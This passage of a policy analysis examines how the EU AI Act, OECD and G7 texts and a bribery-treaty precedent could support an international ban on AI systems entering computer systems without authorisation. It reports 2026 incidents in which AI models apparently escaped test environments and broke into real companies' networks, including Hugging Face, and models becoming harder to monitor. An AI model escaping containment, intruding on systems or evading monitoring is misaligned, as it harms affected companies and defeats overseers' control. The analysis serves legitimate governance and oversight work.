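The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, except for some open-source models, document the model.

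The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the provider learns that it will.

The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact. This flexibility helps because compute thresholds become outdated. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach 10^26 FLOP, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower and may well cover them.

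The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three more months. A treaty could use a similar procedure for its technical annexes, although states outside the EU may be unwilling to give an international body so much power.

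Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission's examples of systemic risk include offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Unauthorised entry by a model could therefore involve at least two of the risks providers must manage. But Article 55 does not specify how far providers must reduce these risks.

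### Does the Code of Practice contain red lines?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does.

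The safety and security chapter requires signatories to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. A signatory first sets its criteria, normally as tiers based on measurable capabilities. It then tests the model, compares the results with the tiers and allows a safety margin for what the tests might have missed. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It might have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already available.

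For the rule on computer systems, a developer might create a tier for models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. It might then decide the risk is acceptable if the model runs in a closed environment and a monitor can stop it. Another developer could define the tier differently, or accept the same capability with weaker monitoring.

This can reasonably be called a red line, because the developer commits in advance to conditions under which it must stop developing or releasing the model. The AI Office can question the criteria and, if necessary, evaluate the model itself.

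A red line prohibits something specific, whereas the Code requires each developer to decide what is unacceptable and then respect that decision. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code without ever ruling out unauthorised entry. A treaty could build on this procedure, but the parties would have to agree on at least some of the lines themselves.

### What the AI Office can do

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. These rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Before then, it had to negotiate for access to new models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had approached the Commission, while cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the time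 that companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models from August 2026.

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers:

1. It can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92). It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
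3. It can request changes (Article 93). These include measures to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, as well as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
4. It can impose fines (Article 101).

Article 93 words the third power as a "request," but a provider that refuses can face a fine. AP describes the ultimate sanction as losing access to the EU market.

If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding and close the matter. Making voluntary commitments enforceable is part of what the Global Call asks for, but the Commission can do this for only one provider at a time.

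The Commission has sources of information besides what providers disclose. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and the Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers.

National authorities enforce most of the Article 5 prohibitions. The AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect premises and interview people, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

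### The fines for a large developer

The maximum fine is either a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the percentages determine the ceiling:

| Breach | Maximum fine | For a turnover of €40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% | 0.07 × €40 billion = €2.8 billion |
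| Breach of the duties for general-purpose models, or failure to cooperate with the Commission | €15 million or 3% | 0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion |

In both rows, the percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million. Small and medium-sized companies that breach Article 5 face the lower of the two amounts.

The actual fine could be far smaller. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

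Article 5 does not list unauthorised entry into computer systems by a model, so the 3% ceiling on fines would apply if the provider had neglected its duties. A firm that let its model break into hospital networks would face a lower maximum fine than one that used AI to infer its employees' emotions.

### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date is more likely than the 29 August given by Mondaq, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received requests.

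One set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. It asked for those summaries and for details of how the companies complied with copyright law. A second set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these requests asked, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

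Commission officials said in a news report carried by Euronext that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before making them public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient.

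The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The effectiveness of a reporting duty therefore depends on how well developers monitor their own systems.

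As of early December, the Commission had not announced an infringement finding or a fine against Anthropic or OpenAI. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

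Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do next. Soares reported that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. AP said the Office was adding another 38 people, but according to Soares those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. This seems sensible, since evaluating even one such model could occupy much of the safety team.

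Two of the organisations behind the Global Call, CeSIA and The Future Society, have called for the full use of these powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter to EU leaders, Uuk reports, they also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including figures for training compute. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the stricter rules by understating how much compute it used.

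### What the Act does not cover

The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system sold to both hospitals and armed forces is still subject to the Act in its civilian use. But the Act places no limits on an intelligence agency that uses a dedicated AI system to break into foreign networks. If a treaty copied this exemption, the states most capable of such attacks would remain free to carry them out.

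#### Research and testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company releases a model (Article 2(8)), nor to AI developed solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)). *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that these exceptions often fail to match how researchers work, so the Act may still cover some research.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A model that escapes from a closed test hardly fits this definition.

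Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. A Commission official said that the Commission would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

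Scannell's reading fits Article 2(8) better, because the exemption there does not depend on where the consequences occur. The Commission may have a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks arising from a model's "development". Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

This argument works best for a model that was already on the market when it was tested, because the exemption covers only testing before release, and less well for an unreleased model, such as the internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents. The result version of the rule on computer systems would avoid the dispute because it expressly covers training and testing.

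#### Models used only inside a company

The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. These duties do not appear to cover a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, such as one used only by the developer's own staff in California. The Article 5 prohibitions can apply to a company's internal use of an AI system in the EU, because the Act treats a system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use there.

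The AI Office may still learn that such a model exists, because providers must notify the European Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. But a company with no plans to sell the model in Europe could argue that even this duty does not apply. This is a serious gap for behaviour red lines, since a model can break into a computer system without being on sale.

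#### Reach beyond the EU market

The Act covers any developer that supplies the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. It can also cover a foreign AI system if people use its output in the EU. But a developer that avoids the EU altogether has no duties under the Act, even if its model attacks a company in Brazil. If the Commission had a model withdrawn from the EU market, the developer could still offer it elsewhere.

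There is also a temporary gap, because providers that released a general-purpose model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act.

### How easily the EU can change the Act

The 2026 amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. These systems serve sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or border control, and the Act permits them under strict conditions. The EU moved the start date for most of the rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

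According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards companies needed were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess compliance. The Commission had proposed a conditional delay, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, only six days before the original deadline.

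This shows that the EU can change its rules without asking anyone outside the Union. If a treaty had required its parties to apply the Act's high-risk rules from the date set in the Act, the treaty's start date would have moved too. The change does not show that the EU is abandoning its red lines, since the law that moved the date also added two prohibitions, and the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule.

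### Unauthorised entry under the Act

When a model enters other people's computer systems without authorisation, the legal position depends on who runs the model, where, and at what stage:

| Situation | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A released model breaks into a company while working for a customer | The entry itself is not a breach; the provider may have breached its duty to assess and mitigate the risk |
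| A model escapes from a test before release and enters a company in the EU | Disputed |
| The same model enters a company elsewhere, with no effect on the EU market | Probably not covered |
| A model that its developer uses only internally, outside the EU, enters another company's system | Probably not covered, unless the effect on the EU market is enough |
| An intelligence agency uses a dedicated AI system to enter a foreign network | Exempt |
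| A provider ignores the AI Office's formal questions about a break-in | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |

Other laws still apply where the Act does not. Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with EU law, and a break-in may violate national hacking laws. But those laws are a poor substitute if they require proof that a person intended the intrusion.

The reporting duty also has a gap. A "serious incident" under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model entered a company's network, read commercial secrets and left, the incident might not qualify. The EU would need a broader reporting duty under a treaty that treated every unauthorised entry as a breach.

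The EU could close part of the gap by adding the rule to Article 5. The Commission has to review the list of prohibitions every year, and the ban on sexual imagery provides a model for the wording. One possible version would be:

> It is prohibited to place on the market an AI system for which entering other people's computer systems without authorisation is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it.

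This would create a red line on behaviour and raise the maximum fine from 3% to 7% of turnover. But it would not cover a model that escaped from a test before release unless the EU also amended Article 2(8).

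## What the OECD Principles and other non-binding texts can contribute

The EU AI Act can lead to fines, but only for developers with some connection to the EU. Several non-binding texts have the support of many more governments, including the United States. Nobody can enforce these texts as they stand, but a treaty could borrow their definitions and some of their wording. The OECD has already turned one recommendation, on foreign bribery, into a treaty with compulsory reviews.

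### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024.

OECD recommendations are not legally binding. They are political commitments, and the OECD expects governments that adhere to them to do their best to carry them out. The OECD can also adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on its members. A Decision on AI could be quicker than a treaty, but any member could exempt itself by abstaining.

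The Principles had 47 adherents in May 2024, according to the OECD (2024). These were the EU, the OECD's 38 members (including the United States) and eight non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. China and India were not adherents. However, in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes both countries, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation.

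The Recommendation contains two separate lists of five:

| Principles for everyone who develops or uses AI | Recommendations to governments |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Invest in AI research and development |
| Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI, including access to data and computing |
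| Transparency and explainability | Shape policies that work across borders |
| Robustness, security and safety | Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market |
| Accountability | Cooperate internationally on trustworthy AI |

### Whether anyone can breach a principle

Most of the principles are aims, and nobody could say when a company had failed to pursue "inclusive growth". The principle on safety is more concrete, but it only requires that AI systems pose no "unreasonable" risks, a term the Recommendation does not define.

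The 2024 revision of the OECD Principles added a provision that comes closer to a rule. It calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

The OECD provision resembles one of the example red lines listed by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a ban on developing AI systems that cannot be shut down immediately if people lose control of them. A developer with no means of shutting down a dangerous system would fall short of the OECD provision under any interpretation. But a developer that needed three days to do so could argue that its arrangements were appropriate, and no court or OECD body is responsible for deciding whether it was right.

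The transparency principle is probably the easiest to test. Under it, people should know when they are interacting with an AI system, and a tester can check whether a chatbot tells them. The campaign's list includes a similar ban on systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human. Even this principle, however, requires only information "appropriate to the context".

The OECD monitors the Recommendation mainly through a survey in which governments report their AI policies twice a year, and it does not look for breaches. By January 2024 the survey had recorded 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, according to a review by the OECD (2024). These figures are good evidence that governments are paying attention to AI, but a government can publish a strategy without changing what any developer does, so they are weak evidence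 that AI systems are safe.

### A definition that became law

The most successful part of the Recommendation is its definition of an AI system. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The OECD updated the definition in November 2023, partly to clarify that it covers generative AI.

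The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, as the OECD noted in its review. A red lines treaty could do the same, which would spare governments a long argument and let companies work with one definition in several legal systems.

The spread of this definition does not show that prohibitions will spread as easily. A definition does not require anyone to stop doing anything, so governments lose little by agreeing to it. This definition is also broad enough to cover both a simple system that recommends films and an agent that can break into a network, so drafters would need a narrower category for any duty that applies only to dangerous systems.

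### The Hiroshima code of conduct

In 2023, the G7 built on the OECD Principles with the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It lists 11 actions that developers of the most advanced AI should take, including assessing and reducing risks, watching for misuse after release, publishing their systems' capabilities and limitations, sharing information about incidents and protecting their models from theft.

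One passage reads like a set of red lines, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The campaigners' essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* cites it in support of specific prohibitions.

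That reading is generous, because the code does not define "substantial" and says that offensive cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence and may be appropriate to include in a system.

The provisions on testing are more useful. Under them, developers should examine "in secure environments" whether their models have offensive cyber capabilities or can copy themselves. The tests in which Anthropic's models reached real companies in 2026 did not meet that standard. A treaty could make this provision binding fairly easily, since an inspector can check whether a test environment is isolated.

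### What companies report, and who checks it

The OECD has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. Companies answer questions about how they carry out the 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management.

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0, which has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. It also takes account of AI agents, according to the OECD (2026). It is simpler, because the OECD wants more small and medium-sized companies to take part.

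At the end of November, the OECD's public list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Participants range from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, all of which reported in both years. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, had pledged in May to use the new version, but neither Amazon nor Mistral AI had a 2026 report on the list.

No Chinese developers submitted reports. Under the original rules, an organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a related intergovernmental group), or that adhered to the OECD Recommendation. These rules appear to have excluded companies based in China.

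The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. It could therefore publish a company's description of safeguards that the company had never built.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports and surveyed people who work on AI. It found most answers too general to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions only required a company to confirm that it had a certain policy.

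Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether an independent auditor has checked any part of a report and, if so, who the auditor was and what they found. This would make the reports more credible without requiring the OECD to inspect the companies. Bogen and colleagues also found that preparing a report helped some companies clarify responsibilities and notice gaps in their procedures.

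Stricter comparison would probably meet resistance. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants in the first round strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The objection is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, because a company that dislikes its ranking can leave. Under a treaty, governments could make reporting compulsory and check the reports.

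### UNESCO's rejection of social scoring and mass surveillance

The 2021 UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has broader support than any OECD text, since all 193 UNESCO member states have adopted it, according to the Global Call.

Adopting a recommendation requires very little of a government. No inspectors check compliance, and each government can decide for itself that its own programme is not "mass surveillance". A state that monitors its population closely can therefore support the text without changing anything.

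The EU AI Act is a better guide than the UNESCO text to what governments will accept in a binding law. The Act bans social scoring only under certain conditions, and it has narrower limits rather than a general ban on mass surveillance, with exceptions for the police and national security. EU governments adopted these exceptions even though they broadly support the UNESCO text, so other governments will probably want at least as many.

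State practice that contradicts the UNESCO text also weakens the legal argument for treating it as an emerging rule of customary law. Such law depends on what states do, so if many of them continue surveillance, their votes for a recommendation cannot make up for it.

The text still has some value in negotiations. A government that has publicly rejected social scoring will find it awkward to oppose the principle of a ban, so talks can start with the definition and the exceptions. But both of UNESCO's prohibitions are use red lines, so negotiators cannot take wording for a behaviour red line from them.

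### How a recommendation on bribery became a treaty

Before the 1990s, most countries punished people who bribed their own officials but not companies that bribed officials abroad. The OECD adopted a recommendation against foreign bribery in 1994. Governments signed a binding convention in December 1997, and it entered into force in February 1999, less than five years after the recommendation.

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires each party to make bribing a foreign public official a crime, and each party enforces that law itself. The OECD has no power to prosecute anyone. A red lines treaty would apply to AI companies in much the same way, through national laws that each party passes and enforces.

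The results are substantial but uneven. The OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026) reports that from 1999 to the end of 2024, the 46 parties convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, or about 41 a year in total. They also imposed 201 administrative and civil sanctions. But 16 of the parties had not reported a sanction of any kind. New criminal sanctions against individuals also fell, from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards.

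These figures do not measure how much bribery the convention prevented, because a country with no convictions might have honest companies or inactive prosecutors. The online encyclopaedia entry *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* also mentions a 2021 study which found that the convention may have increased bribery by companies from countries outside it. An AI treaty could have a similar effect if developers in non-member countries gained customers by taking risks that developers in member countries could not.

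Countries are still joining the OECD's anti-bribery convention. *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine completed the process in December 2026 and that its foreign minister called this a milestone towards OECD membership. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally applied to join in 2025. A red lines treaty would attract more countries if joining it also helped them towards something else they wanted.

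### Peer review

In a peer review, parties to an agreement examine whether another party is complying with it. The parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention do this through the OECD Working Group on Bribery. Its reviews are stronger than ordinary self-reporting because every party must undergo them, no country can veto the findings, and the group publishes all its reports.

According to the OECD, the current phase of reviews, Phase 4, focuses on how well a country enforces the convention, problems specific to that country, and recommendations it has not yet carried out. The group makes recommendations, and the country must later report on what it has done about them.

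In Spain, for example, reviewers identified where the country was falling short but could not make it act. They gave it 70 recommendations in 2022. By the time of the follow-up report, Spain had fully implemented 15, partly implemented 21 and not implemented the other 34, according to the National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025).

Peer review also cannot stop a powerful party from changing its priorities. In 2025, the White House ordered a pause in new criminal cases under the American law on foreign bribery, according to Foley Hoag's *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* (2026). Guidelines issued that June steered prosecutors towards cases that affected American interests, such as those involving drug cartels or harm to American competitors. The Justice Department continued to bring cases in 2026 but also sought to dismiss some high-profile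 prosecutions, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

For the rule on computer systems, reviewers could ask a government whether its law prohibits unauthorised entry by AI models and covers testing. For each publicly known break-in, they could then check whether the regulator investigated, what it concluded and whether it imposed a penalty. Generalist lawyers and officials could do most of this work, but they would need technical help to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Governments might also refuse to discuss break-ins that involved national security.

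### Whether AI shares the conditions that helped the bribery treaty

The convention probably came about largely for commercial reasons. The United States had outlawed foreign bribery in 1977, and American companies complained that foreign competitors could still pay bribes to win contracts. The American government therefore had a strong reason to want other exporting countries to adopt the same rule.

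The EU is in a partly similar position today, because it has a binding AI law and would benefit if others had one too. But the AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so European developers are at a disadvantage mainly in other markets. Few of the leading developers are based in the EU. Many are based in the United States, which has so far preferred an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

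The bribery negotiators also benefited from having many of the main exporting countries in one organisation. The countries in the Working Group now account for more than two-thirds of world exports and almost 90% of outgoing foreign direct investment. Advanced AI is even more concentrated, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A treaty would therefore need very few ratifications to cover most of them. But China is not an OECD member, and an agreement that lacked either country would leave out many of the leading developers.

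The bribery precedent applies best to AI in the wording of the rule. Governments already treated bribery as a crime and only had to extend the offence to foreign officials. Similarly, most countries already have laws against hacking, so a ban on unauthorised entry into computer systems by AI models would extend a familiar offence. The precedent would be much harder to follow for a vague behaviour such as power-seeking.

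The bribery convention works mainly by punishing people after the act, so it is a good precedent for the result version of the rule on computer systems, under which any unauthorised entry is a breach. It is much less useful for the safeguards version, which requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before testing or releasing a capable model.

Timing is also a problem. Five years was quick for a treaty, but governments had only 15 months under the Global Call. The OECD AI Principles are already more than seven years old, and the OECD has not started to turn them into a convention.

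### Unauthorised entry under the OECD texts

The OECD Principles cover testing before release, most of which the EU AI Act exempts. The OECD safety principle applies throughout a system's "entire lifecycle", and the Recommendation lists testing as part of that lifecycle. The principle therefore applied to the 2026 tests in which models entered real companies' systems. The developers could argue that they did not breach it because the risk was not "unreasonable" given what they knew at the time.

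The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI to classify news reports. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) links the break-ins to the principle on robustness and digital security and treats them as harm to property. Another entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies a similar event as disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither entry represents the OECD's official views. The monitor is useful for noticing incidents, but a treaty body could not rely on such inconsistent labels to decide whether a state or company had broken a rule.

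People harmed by a break-in might also be able to complain under the OECD's separate guidelines for multinational enterprises. Countries that follow these guidelines have National Contact Points (NCPs), offices that receive complaints about companies. The Accountability Toolkit's *NCP Complaint Pathfinder* explains that a complaint may be possible if the company operates or has its headquarters in one of these countries. Patients whose records a model had exposed could try this route, but the guidelines are voluntary, so complaints cannot replace a regulator that can impose fines.

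In 2026 the OECD published guidance on how AI companies should follow the guidelines, in six steps that include preventing harm and helping to remedy it. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, calls the guidance useful in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but criticises it for failing to identify the many risks of AI to people and the environment.

Drafters could take several parts of the rule on computer systems from these texts, but not the prohibition itself:

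| Part of the rule | What the existing texts supply | What drafters would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The OECD term "AI actors", which includes organisations that deploy or operate AI | Who is responsible when several organisations are involved |
| What it covers | The OECD definition of an AI system | A narrower category for duties that apply before release |
| When it applies | The OECD definition of the lifecycle, which includes testing | A binding duty at each stage |
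| The prohibited act | Only a call to test for offensive cyber capabilities, in the Hiroshima code | The ban, with definitions of "enter" and "authorisation" |
| Stopping the model | The OECD provision on overriding and decommissioning systems | A time limit, and no exception for what is "appropriate" |
| Supervision | Peer review, as under the Anti-Bribery Convention | A duty to accept reviews, and access to technical evidence |

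The provision on overriding systems could become a useful companion to the ban. One possible wording would be:

> Any organisation that operates an AI system must be able to stop it within ten minutes of learning that it has entered another person's computer system without authorisation.

The ten-minute limit is only an example, and technical experts would need to set the real figure. Unlike the OECD provision, this rule would let an inspector run a drill and time it.

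## Choosing a forum and the first member states

Drafters who have agreed on the wording of a ban still need somewhere to negotiate it. The four main options are a negotiation open to all UN members, a coalition of willing states, talks that start between the United States and China, and a protocol (an additional agreement) to an existing treaty.

The table shows how fast each route is, whether one state can block it, and how many leading AI developers it would cover. Most of these developers are American or Chinese, so coverage depends largely on those two countries.

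| Route | Speed | Can one state block it? | Leading developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN negotiation | Probably several years | Not if states vote; yes if they require consensus | Potentially all, but any state can refuse to join |
| Coalition of willing states | Perhaps one or two years | No | Few at first |
| United States and China | Quick for a political understanding, uncertain for a treaty | Yes, either of them | Most |
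| Protocol to an existing treaty | Depends on the treaty | Yes, if the treaty requires consensus | Depends on who has joined the treaty |

### A negotiation at the United Nations

The UN has the widest membership and already has two bodies for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* lists the Dialogue's goals as helping to build safe systems, making different countries' rules compatible and encouraging open innovation, but does not list negotiating a treaty.

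When the Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system to govern AI and said the world had only a short time to create safeguards, according to Africanews' *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation* (2026). States did not begin treaty negotiations in response.

The scientific panel may be more useful to drafters. In September it published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI agents, using the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the brief's warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Negotiators would therefore have an independent assessment of at least one incident.

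#### The Security Council

The Security Council could act fastest, because it can impose duties on every UN member without waiting for ratification. It did so in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and other non-state groups. But each of the five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, has a veto.

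The Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026 suggested that the United States would use its veto. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "new global governance structures" and said that dialogue at the UN must not drift towards global governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position. According to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), he wanted a global governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency response measures. But he wanted it to run by consensus, which would let China block any rule it disliked. His speech is evidence that China wants talks, but not that it would accept a particular prohibition.

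#### Voting in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. On 24 November, its Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

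A UN committee backed Russia's draft resolution on AI regulation by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. China, India, Brazil and Egypt voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The full General Assembly is due to consider it in December.

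Western countries opposed the draft. Russia's deputy ambassador said they were using pretexts to delay decisions, most clearly in discussions of technology sharing and development assistance, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is only one side's account. By contrast, Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in July 2024.

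A majority can therefore approve a text on AI over Western objections, but Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The same support would also have fallen short of the default two-thirds majority for adopting a treaty at an international conference. Excluding abstentions, 136 states voted, so adoption would have required 91 votes, 12 more than the text received.

The UN General Assembly can start work on a treaty even when its members are divided. In December 2019, it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a cybercrime convention that Russia had proposed. It adopted the convention in December 2024. A red lines treaty that took as long would not be adopted until the early 2030s, and states would still have to ratify it.

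The dispute over the Russian draft also suggests that a UN treaty might require concessions on access to technology. Many developing countries would probably want that access in return for supporting safety rules, and Western governments have just voted against the draft, which called for wider access.

#### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

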